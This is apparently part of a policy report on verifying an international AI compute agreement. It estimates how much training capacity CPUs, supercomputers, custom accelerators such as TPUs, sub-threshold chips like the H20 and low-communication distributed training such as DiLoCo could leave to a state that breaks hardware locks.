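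| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Chips to equal 10,000 H100e | Power for those chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A64FX | 0.012 | 1,024 | 814,000 | about 145 MW |
| Xeon 6, 128 cores | 0.26 | 845 | 38,000 | 19 MW |
| LX2 | 0.24 | about 4,000 | 41,000 | 29 MW |
| H100 | 1 | 3,350 | 10,000 | 7 MW |

The A64FX's power figure is Fugaku's total power divided by its number of nodes, so it includes memory and networking. The Xeon's bandwidth figure assumes twelve channels of the fastest memory Intel used in its tests.

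A CPU cluster with the speed of 10,000 H100s would use about three to four times as much electricity as the H100s, making it easier to find by satellite. CPUs also cost more for the same speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the price of Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell chip, at almost five times that of the top CPUs of 2025. If the B300 does 16-bit work about as fast as the B200, it is nearly nine times faster than the Xeon, so each unit of computing speed costs almost twice as much on CPUs. Nobody is likely to build such a cluster in secret when accelerators are available.

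A leader that broke the agreement might not have to build a CPU cluster, because AI data centres already contain large numbers of CPUs. The servers in one part of France's Jean Zay supercomputer each have four H100s and two 48-core Intel CPUs, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). At 2 GHz, the two CPUs have a combined peak of 0.2 H100e. If a lock stopped only the four H100s, the server would keep about 5% of its peak speed, along with its memory and fast network.

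With eight B200s in the server instead, the CPUs' share would be about 1%, and it would be lower still in many Blackwell systems, whose Grace CPUs lack comparable matrix units. But the five largest American owners had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and even 1% of that is 140,000 H100e at peak. A lock inside the accelerator would leave the CPUs running, while a locked enclosure that cuts power to the whole server would shut them down too.

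### Chinese supercomputers without accelerators

LineShine shows how far a state can take the CPU approach. It has 22,680 nodes with two LX2s each, for a combined peak of about 10,900 H100e, and draws around 42 megawatts. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (June 2026) ranked it the world's fastest supercomputer on a test that uses 64-bit numbers. It placed fourth on a test that allows shorter numbers, behind three American machines with accelerators.

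China's CPU-only supercomputer has run AI work at well below its peak speed. TechRadar's *China unveils a CPU-only supercomputer capable of 1.54 exaflops* gives its training speed as 1.54 × 10^18 operations a second on 20,480 nodes. If the work used 16-bit numbers, that was about 16% of peak, compared with the 40% assumed in earlier examples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained a model of the forces between atoms on two large supercomputers. Their code reached 24% of peak on the machine with Arm CPUs and 36% on the one with GPUs. They used 32-bit numbers and a more demanding training method than language models need, so the gap between the two machines is more informative than either percentage.

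Language-model researchers had already used an older Chinese design, the new-generation Sunway. In 2022, Ma and colleagues described BaGuaLu, software for training very large models on more than 37 million Sunway cores. They ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 10^18 operations a second and showed that the machine could handle one with 174 trillion. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a small part of the network, so it needed far less arithmetic than its parameter count suggests. The achievement was mainly in software and scale. At just over 10^18 operations a second, GPT-4's training computation would take about eight months.

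Sunway's peak is higher than that result suggests. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) lists 102,400 nodes, each capable of 55 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total of about 5,700 H100e. Memory is a weakness because each node's 96 GB has a bandwidth of 307 GB a second, less than a tenth of an H100's bandwidth, according to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021).

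Sunway also shows that public lists can miss large machines. Its 64-bit peak would put it among the fastest supercomputers, but it is not in the November 2026 top ten. TOP500 (2026) noted at the time that LineShine was still the only big new Chinese system reported. Operators choose whether to submit their machines, so a rival could use the list to confirm a declaration but not to show that it is complete.

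### American machines and the question of exemptions

The three fastest American government supercomputers get most of their speed from accelerators. The table compares their peak 16-bit speed with that of the CPU-only machines and assumes that training can use 40% of that peak, which is generous to the CPU-only machines.

| Machine | Main processors | H100e | Years to reach 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
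| El Capitan (US) | AMD MI300A | about 45,000 | 1.8 |
| Aurora (US) | Intel Max 1550 | 29,000 | 2.7 |
| Frontier (US) | AMD MI250X | 14,000 | 5.5 |
| LineShine (China) | LX2 CPUs | 10,900 | 7.2 |
| New Sunway (China) | SW26010-Pro CPUs | 5,700 | 14 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | A64FX CPUs | 2,000 | 41 |

Scientists already train AI models on these American machines. In 2023, Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that they had tested training models of up to a trillion parameters on Frontier. The largest ran at 32% of peak speed on 3,072 accelerators, about a twelfth of the machine. *AERIS* (2025) describes a weather model trained on Aurora. Unlike a state switching to CPUs, the United States would need little new software to use these supercomputers for language models.

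The US government would have strong reasons to ask for an exemption from the locks. Its El Capitan supercomputer simulates nuclear weapons, and American officials rely on these simulations because the country no longer tests the weapons. If China held the licence keys, it could interrupt that work during any dispute, and inspectors checking the locks might learn something about the weapons. China would presumably want a similar exemption for its own military supercomputers.

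The rival could probably tolerate an exemption for supercomputers at their current sizes. The three American machines total about 89,000 H100e, which is 0.6% of the capacity the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025 and about 5% of the Chinese fleet, including the median estimate of smuggled chips. Even if the three machines could run as a single system, they would need almost a year to perform 10^27 FLOP.

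The exempt fleet could grow quickly. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy and Nvidia announced plans for Solstice, a government supercomputer with 100,000 Blackwell chips. If its chips ran at the B200's speed, it would add 225,000 H100e and bring the exempt machines to about 17% of that Chinese fleet. An exemption would therefore need a cap on total H100e, because a list of approved laboratories or purposes would let the government keep enlarging the machines. The rival would have to count everything under the cap as residual compute.

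It is also hard to check what computers are used for at laboratories that do several kinds of work. The supercomputing centre at Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research for the US, serves thousands of users at various security levels. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes how researchers there used up to 256 H100-type chips to train a model on the binary code of computer programs. That model had only 350 million parameters, but an inspector who could not see classified jobs would have trouble telling a larger training run from a weapons simulation.

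A lock that disabled only number formats shorter than 64 bits might avoid part of the problem. Weapons and physics simulations rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. El Capitan's 64-bit peak is about 6% of its 16-bit peak, so such a lock would remove most of its value for AI and leave the traditional simulations running. But it would also stop much of the newer science. Dongarra counts 14 projects that used LineShine for entries to the Gordon Bell prizes, the main awards in supercomputing, and several used AI while others used low-precision arithmetic. American laboratories are also adopting these methods and would probably resist the restriction.

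### What CPUs still do well

A server CPU has enough memory for **running models**, but often too little bandwidth. Intel's *Performance Index* describes a test of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a server with two Xeon 6 chips and 1,536 GB of memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the model occupies 7 GB. One chip could read it about 120 times a second, so it could generate at most about 120 tokens a second for one user, which is fast enough for conversation.

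The same server could hold two copies of the 640 GB model from earlier examples. If the server had to read the whole model for each token, it would generate fewer than three tokens a second for one user. A mixture-of-experts model would run faster because it reads only part of its parameters for each token. Even slow copies could search old documents or look for flaws in software over several weeks.

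**Preparing training data** suits CPUs because it involves a lot of sorting, filtering and copying and relatively little matrix arithmetic. For Lucie 7B, a French language model, engineers used Jean Zay's CPUs to convert the training text into tokens before training began on the H100s. The training text was about 2.3 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes. A leader planning a breach could prepare its data in advance on ordinary servers and start training as soon as it had enough unlocked accelerators.

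**Hosting environments for reinforcement learning** is a newer use. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. If the task is to repair a program, the environment is a small isolated computer where the model can edit files and run tests. The model usually runs on accelerators, while the files, tests and scoring run on CPUs. At four cores each, 100,000 such environments would need 400,000 cores, or about 3,100 of the largest Xeon 6 chips. Any large cloud company has far more, so the main limit on the number of environments would be how many unlocked accelerators the leader had to run the model.

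## Custom AI chips and chips below the legal definition

A leader could openly own a large stock of unlocked accelerators if the agreement's definition of an accelerator left them out. Google's TPU is among the most powerful AI chips in the world, but Google designs it, so a lock that only Nvidia fits would not cover it. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the performance limits in American export law, so a definition that used those limits would exclude it.

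### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Google began designing TPUs more than a decade ago for its own services. It trained its Gemini 2.5 models on TPU v5p chips and also trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs. Amazon trained its Nova models partly on the first version of its Trainium chip. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips for its Claude models. Microsoft and Meta use their own chips, Maia and MTIA, mainly to run finished models. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Maia 200 was running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models.

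| Family | Known quantity | Recent version | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google TPU | almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 | TPU v7 | 4,614 | 192 GB |
| Amazon Trainium | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 | Trainium3 | 2,517 | 144 GB |
| Meta MTIA | hundreds of thousands of chips | MTIA 400 | 6,000 | 288 GB |
| Microsoft Maia | not published | Maia 200 | about 5,000 | 216 GB |
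| Nvidia Hopper, for comparison | 4 million chips outside China by October 2025 | H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB |

The TPU quantity is Epoch AI's estimate, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million, while Amazon and Nvidia disclosed their own figures. Epoch AI leaves Microsoft's and Meta's chips out of its totals but says these companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, so Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal roughly 930,000 H100e. Together with the TPUs, that makes about 4.9 million H100e, or a third of what the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025. If an agreement locked only Nvidia and AMD chips, the leader would keep all of this capacity after a breach. It would have almost three times the capacity of the Chinese fleet, with the median estimate of smuggled chips counted in that fleet. At 40% of peak speed, the leader's unlocked chips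 could perform 10^27 FLOP in six days.

Google would lose the least. TPUs provide about three-quarters of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other large cloud companies rely mostly on Nvidia. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses only part of Google's capacity, slightly under half by an Epoch AI researcher's guess, but a government that had broken the agreement could redirect the rest.

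Custom chips' share is also growing. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips will rise by 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate that would put Google's output in the same range as Nvidia's.

Custom AI chips are harder for outsiders to count. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the search for chips would start with chipmakers' sales records, but Google doesn't sell the TPUs it installs in its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates TPU numbers from the AI revenue of Broadcom, Google's design partner, and the likely price of each chip. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, based on evidence from data centres and analysts, was 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times the number Amazon later disclosed. The difference equals about 730,000 H100e, or two-fifths of the Chinese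 fleet. Inspectors with access to Broadcom's orders and the factory's shipping records should be able to count far more accurately.

They would also have to follow TPUs to other companies' buildings, because Google has begun selling the chips outside its cloud business. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) lists Apple, Meta and Oracle among Google's TPU clients.

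### One lock for several kinds of chip

Much of a lock doesn't depend on the chip it's in. Every chip family could use the same licence format, signature check, protected key and counter, so engineers could design one security module and supply it to all the companies. Many accelerators already combine several pieces of silicon in one package. A recent Broadcom package, for instance, has four computing dies, one input-output die and six memory modules. The security module could be another die in such a package or a block within the input-output die.

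Connecting the module is harder to standardise. The module has to control something the chip cannot run without, such as its clock or its access to memory, and each chip family handles these differently. Engineers would have to show for every design that nobody can use a test port or old firmware to start the chip without a licence. If licences permit an amount of work instead of a period of time, the chips also need a common unit, because a 4-bit operation is a smaller task than a 16-bit one. Multiplying the number of operations by their bit length, as American export rules do, would provide one.

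Inspectors would have to test each family separately, but this wouldn't take many chips. If 1% of the chips in a large family have faulty locks, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty lock, however large the family is. Testing six families would take 1,800 chips.

Few companies would have to take part. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes the custom chips for all the big American cloud companies, and that Broadcom and Marvell have about 95% of the market for helping other companies design such chips. Broadcom works for Google, Meta and OpenAI, so engineers who had fitted the module to a TPU could apply much of what they learned to OpenAI's chip. If Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell all adopted the module, and inspectors at TSMC checked each new design before production, nearly all advanced American accelerators would have one. If companies also used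 a second foundry, such as Samsung or Intel, inspectors would have to check designs there too.

The best time to introduce the lock would be when a company switches chip generations. According to Epoch AI, TPU production tends to switch quickly, with little overlap between generations, although Google makes training-focused and inference-optimised chips in parallel. Nearly every new TPU could therefore carry a lock soon after a changeover, but a company that missed it might keep making unlocked chips until the next one. Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters, so it would also have to redesign an older chip or stop making it early.

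### How the H20 stayed below the limits

American export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed times bit length. The calculation uses whichever bit length gives the highest result and ignores any gain from skipping zeros. For 16-bit numbers, with speeds in trillions of operations a second:

- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

The 8-bit results are practically the same.

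The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a company could replace one large chip with several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit. Cutting a chip in half halves its TPP but leaves its density unchanged. The H100 and H20 both use a die of 814 square millimetres, so the density is about 19.4 for the H100 and 2.9 for the H20.

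Under the limits that the US government adopted in October 2023, a data-centre chip is restricted if it meets both conditions in any row:

| TPP of at least | Performance density of at least |
| --- | --- |
| 4,800 | no minimum |
| 2,400 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 3.2 |

The H100 meets the conditions in all three rows. The H20 falls about 1% short of the TPP minimum in the second row and 9% short of the density minimum in the third.

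Neither measure includes memory. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's, but gave it more memory (96 GB, against 80) and more memory bandwidth (4,000 GB a second, against 3,350). It also kept the H100's fast links between chips. To run a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, a chip has to read 70 GB for each token. For a single user, that limits the H20 to 57 tokens a second and the H100 to 48. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, likewise found the H20 about 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

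The H20's advantage depends on the job. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. With the 70-billion-parameter model, an H20 can generate at most about 2,100 tokens a second in total, a rate the H100 can reach with about 44 users. The H20 also needs at least 4.7 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt, compared with 0.7 for the H100. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must read each user's stored record from memory separately.

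Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Their combined arithmetic speed is only 150,000 H100e, so at 40% of peak they would need more than six months to perform 10^27 FLOP. But they have enough memory to hold 150,000 copies of the 640 GB model in the earlier examples, eight times as many as 150,000 H100s could hold. If the lock bargain used the same limits, American companies could openly make chips like these for the leader. A rival that counted only H100e would then badly underestimate what these chips could do after a breach.

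The H20's legal status has changed several times. Nvidia began shipping the chip to China in February 2024, and in April 2025 the White House announced that it would restrict sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 (Fortune, 2025). The US government reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August (The Express Tribune, *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, 2025). Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, apparently to promote domestic chips (IFP, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 2025).

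In January 2026 the US export bureau, BIS, began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that the change also covers less advanced chips, which would include the H20. Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping any licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She didn't name the H20, but it belongs to the Hopper generation. At the end of 2026, the US could in principle license H20 exports to China, but Nvidia appears to have stopped supplying the chip.

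### Other specialised chips

Any chip that can do general matrix arithmetic quickly could add to the residual, whatever its maker calls it. The label "inference chip" often describes the market the maker is targeting. Epoch AI classes the TPU v6e as inference-optimised, but Google says it trained Gemini 2.0 on that chip.

Some inference chips are poor at training. The American company Groq's first chip has about 0.23 GB of very fast memory on the chip and none outside it. Running the 70 GB model would take more than 300 of these chips, and storing everything needed to train it, at 16 bytes per parameter, would take almost 4,900. The chips still count in full toward the capacity for running finished models.

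Cerebras, another American company, makes a processor from almost an entire silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, 57 times the area of an H100 die. Developers have trained language models on Cerebras systems. A register that counted chips would list the WSE-3 as one chip, so inspectors would also have to record its speed and memory.

FPGAs are chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after purchase. Telephone networks, aircraft and laboratories use them for many non-AI jobs. They can multiply matrices, but even Intel's Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA designed for AI, peaks at 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it would take 14 of them to match one H100. Many FPGAs already check a signature on their configuration file at start-up, which would be a natural place to check a licence too. Because most FPGAs could do little AI work, an agreement could reasonably require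 locks or registration only for large collections of them.

The count can exclude Bitcoin mining machines. Their chips only compute the SHA-256 hash, using fixed circuits for additions, bit shifts and simple logic. They have no circuits for multiplying matrices, and software cannot add any. But a mining label isn't enough to exempt hardware, because people have mined other cryptocurrencies on graphics cards, and Nvidia once sold special versions of its GPUs for mining. Mining sites also deserve inspection, since several companies have converted theirs, along with the power supplies, to AI.

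### Choosing a definition

The table applies three possible definitions to chips from this and earlier sections. The bandwidth threshold of 2,000 GB per second is only an illustration.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | TPP of 4,800 or more | Bandwidth of 2,000 or more | Sold for data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | yes | yes | yes |
| TPU v7 | 36,900 | 7,370 | yes | yes | yes |
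| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | no | yes | yes |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,700 | 1,792 | yes | no | no |
| Xeon 6 server CPU, 128 cores | 4,200 | 845 | no | no | yes |
| Groq's first chip | 6,000 | no external memory | yes | no | yes |
| Bitcoin miner | 0 | no external memory | no | no | no |

A definition based on performance is easy to apply using a chip's specifications and covers every major custom accelerator. However, it misses the H20 and wrongly includes gaming cards. Lowering the threshold enough to include the H20 would also bring in the largest server CPUs, whose TPP is higher than the H20's.

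The export bureau's newest rule has a related gap. Since November 2026, it has required exporters to get a licence to supply covered chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090. In 2025, however, IFP placed the H20 in a less restricted category, either 3A991 or 4A994. If that classification still holds, the H20 would not count towards the limit.

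Adding memory to the definition would solve the H20 problem. IFP proposed two versions. One would restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States already controls when companies sell it separately. This version would miss gaming cards, which use another kind of memory, and Groq's and Cerebras's processors, which keep their fast memory on the chip itself. It would also restrict Fugaku's slow A64FX processor and some chips that hardly matter for AI, such as network chips that use HBM to hold waiting data.

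IFP's other version would set a limit on memory bandwidth. A limit of 2,000 GB a second would cover the H20 and leave out the A64FX, and officials could adjust it as chips improved. It would still miss gaming cards, and it would miss Groq's chip unless it also counted on-chip memory. Most of the chips it wrongly covered would be processors that need fast memory for scientific work. The US government's January 2026 policy uses a limit of this kind, offering case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

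A definition by **design purpose**, like the American exception for gaming cards, spares gamers but exempts their cards even when somebody collects thousands of them. Used alone, it would wrongly cover data-centre chips for storage, networking and video. It also relies on the maker's description, which is a weakness when the maker is in the leader's territory. Moreover, a chip's purpose can reveal little about the computation it does. For example, the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), but a chip designed to rank posts or products also does matrix arithmetic.

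A **named list** leaves the least room for argument. The only chips it wrongly covers are those listed by mistake or now too old to matter, but it misses every chip released after the last revision. Meta plans a new MTIA chip roughly every six months, so if the two governments took a year to agree on each revision, Meta could introduce two unlisted chips in the meantime. Even minor variants could cause disputes. Google announced two more versions of its latest TPUs in November 2026, and the governments would have to decide whether the existing entries covered them.

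The lock bargain would work best if its definition covered any chip above either the performance line or the bandwidth line, including bandwidth on the chip itself. A list could then exempt particular gaming cards and scientific processors, provided nobody gathered too many in one place. The treaty's registration line of 16 H100e could catch such collections, but it would also need a memory limit, because 107 H20s have 16 H100e of arithmetic performance and more than 10,000 GB of memory.

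When foundries make certain advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved, BIS already presumes the chips are restricted unless the companies handling them can show otherwise. An agreement could similarly require a lock in every new advanced chip made at TSMC until its designer shows inspectors that the chip falls below both lines. Bitcoin-mining chips would pass easily. Companies with more complicated chips would have to reveal unreleased designs in a process that includes a rival government, so they would probably insist on a neutral laboratory that reports only whether each chip needs a lock.

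## Training one model across many small sites

The earlier calculations for reaching 10^27 FLOP assumed that every unlocked chip could work on the same training run, which is realistic inside one data centre. Chips in separate buildings exchange data much more slowly, so a leader whose unlocked chips were spread across hundreds of small sites once had little chance of training a large model on them. Low-communication training, in which the sites exchange updates only occasionally, has improved those chances. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72.7 billion parameters that participants trained this way over ordinary internet connections, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

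*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which uses machines that a community contributes. Policy debates often confuse the two. Covenant-72B's training was decentralised. A government breaking the lock bargain would own all its sites and could trust them, so it would avoid some of the hardest problems that Covenant-72B's developers had to solve.

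### How the sites share the work

In ordinary data-parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and exchanges gradients with the others after every step. At 2 bytes each, the gradients of a 72.7-billion-parameter model come to 145 GB. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections.

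Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way round the problem in 2023, called DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication training. It builds on older methods that average copies of a model after training them separately. As Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set it out, the algorithm repeats one round of work:

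1. Every site loads the same shared model, with parameters θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for *H* steps. It uses a standard optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The copies drift apart.
3. Site *m*, whose parameters are now θ_m, works out its change, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, and sends it off.
4. The changes from all *M* sites are averaged: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / *M*.
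5. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. In the simplest version, the new θ is θ − αΔ, where α is the outer learning rate.
6. Every site loads the new model and the next round begins.

Suppose one parameter starts the round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 on one site and 0.80 on another. The changes, 0.10 and 0.20, average 0.15. With α = 1, the new shared value is 0.85, the plain average of the two copies. With α = 0.65, it is about 0.90, a smaller change. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. Its developers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

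The sites communicate once every *H* steps, so traffic falls by a factor of *H*. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo raised *H* to as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites trained for 100 steps at a time, or about 38 minutes, and then spent an average of 8.3 minutes synchronising, so they were computing about 82% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo, which followed in early 2025, removes much of the waiting by letting sites exchange one part of the model at a time while they go on training.

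### Covenant-72B

Unlike INTELLECT-1, which accepted only approved participants, Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, which normally meant at least eight B200s. In an average round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and the system used updates from about 17 of them, with a cap of 20. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run.

Since the participants were strangers, a validator scored samples of their work by checking whether each update improved the model's predictions. Participants lost points if their update helped more with random text than with the text they had been assigned, because that suggested copying. A blockchain coordinated and rewarded the participants. A government using its own sites could skip most of these measures.

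The compression was much stronger than INTELLECT-1's. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced each block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction. The site stored what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update, so small changes that kept the same direction eventually added up to values large enough to send.

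Compressing the 145 GB by a factor of 146 cuts the transfer time at 100 megabits a second from over three hours to about 80 seconds. The true figure may be higher, because the factor of 146 appears to be measured from 4-byte values. If so, each update was about 2 GB and would take 160 seconds. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds on average, with uploads of at most 110 megabits a second, which fits the smaller update better. The sites trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, so with 70 seconds of communication they spent 94.5% of their time computing. With 160-second transfers, it would still have been about 88%.

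A busy site can still run well below its peak speed. The batch size and the length of a round imply that each site did about 4.3 × 10^15 useful operations a second, or 24% of the peak speed of eight B200s. At that pace, 17 sites would need about 81 days to finish the run without interruptions. For a while the run had fewer participants than planned, so the developers extended the schedule. Later the model nearly stopped improving, and cutting α from 1 to 0.65 helped.

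The next table compares the finished model with INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in conventional clusters, K2 from the LLM360 project and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The FLOP figures for the two conventional models use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained over the internet | yes | yes | no | no |
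| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
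| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less computation than either. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different text. LLaMA-2-70B also dates from 2023, and training data have improved since then. The scores are good evidence that low-communication training works at this size, but not of how much it reduced the model's quality. Some internet training runs also go badly. A checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, scored 24.2 on MMLU, about what guessing would get.

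In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation.

### Keeping a run going when sites fail

In the original DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Google researchers removed this weakness in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site, or "learner", trains continuously and reports its progress to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits for a minimum number of learners to report, allows a short grace period for others if there is time to spare, and then updates one part of the model using the reports it has received. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that drops out collects the missed updates when it returns.

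The researchers tested the method by simulating hardware failures during real training runs. In the harshest case, they assumed 2.4 million chips with one interruption per chip per year, about six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run. At that rate, a chip somewhere failed every 13 seconds. With all the chips in one group, the cluster did useful work only 40% of the time, even though it could continue on fewer chips after a failure. Splitting it into 16 independent learners raised this to 86%. The experiments used only thousands of chips, and the researchers reduced the amount of data per step to imitate the failures.

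Google's aim was to keep very large clusters running, but the method also lets a network continue training after inspectors shut down one of its sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across a suspected network.

### What is lost as sites multiply

Averaging copies that have drifted apart gives a different result from training one model. Charles and colleagues measured the difference by training models of several sizes on the same amount of text, with the work split among one, two, four or eight copies that synchronised every 30 steps. The table compares each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the loss from ordinary data-parallel training. A positive number means a worse model.

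| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. Part of the improvement came from the outer optimiser, which helped even with a single copy, so a developer with one large cluster could use it too. Compared with a single copy trained with the outer optimiser, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model were about 1.5% worse.

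These percentages look small, but loss falls slowly as computation increases, so it takes a lot of extra computation to make up for them. Epoch AI reads the experiments as showing that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same, the divisor for *M* sites would be

1.5^(log₈ *M*).

That gives 1.8 for 20 sites and about 6 for 10,000. The 375,000 H100e in the first example needed 77 days to reach 10^27 FLOP on one site. Matching that result would take them 116 days on eight sites and about 15 months on 10,000. The last figure extrapolates very far from experiments with eight copies. Larger models might do better than it suggests, but it also doesn't account for the limits of each site's memory.

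A site with enough memory to hold a whole finished model can run it without these losses, so the rival should count that site's chips in full when it estimates how many AI workers the leader could support.

Reinforcement learning falls in between. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, which sites can do separately before sending back the text. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A leader that had kept its best models after a breach could therefore keep improving them with scattered chips, which would be easier than training a new model.

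### Why each site's memory matters

DiLoCo needs a complete copy of the model at every site, so adding sites lets a run process more text but not train a larger model. By the 16-byte rule, training Covenant-72B takes 1,163 GB of memory, and eight B200s have 1,440 GB. The developers still had to move some data off the chips and back during each round to fit everything.

This restricts how a developer can use additional compute. Charles and colleagues follow a common guideline that a model uses training compute efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with *N* parameters then takes 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP. At 10^27 FLOP, the model would have 2.9 trillion parameters and need about 46,000 GB of memory at every site.

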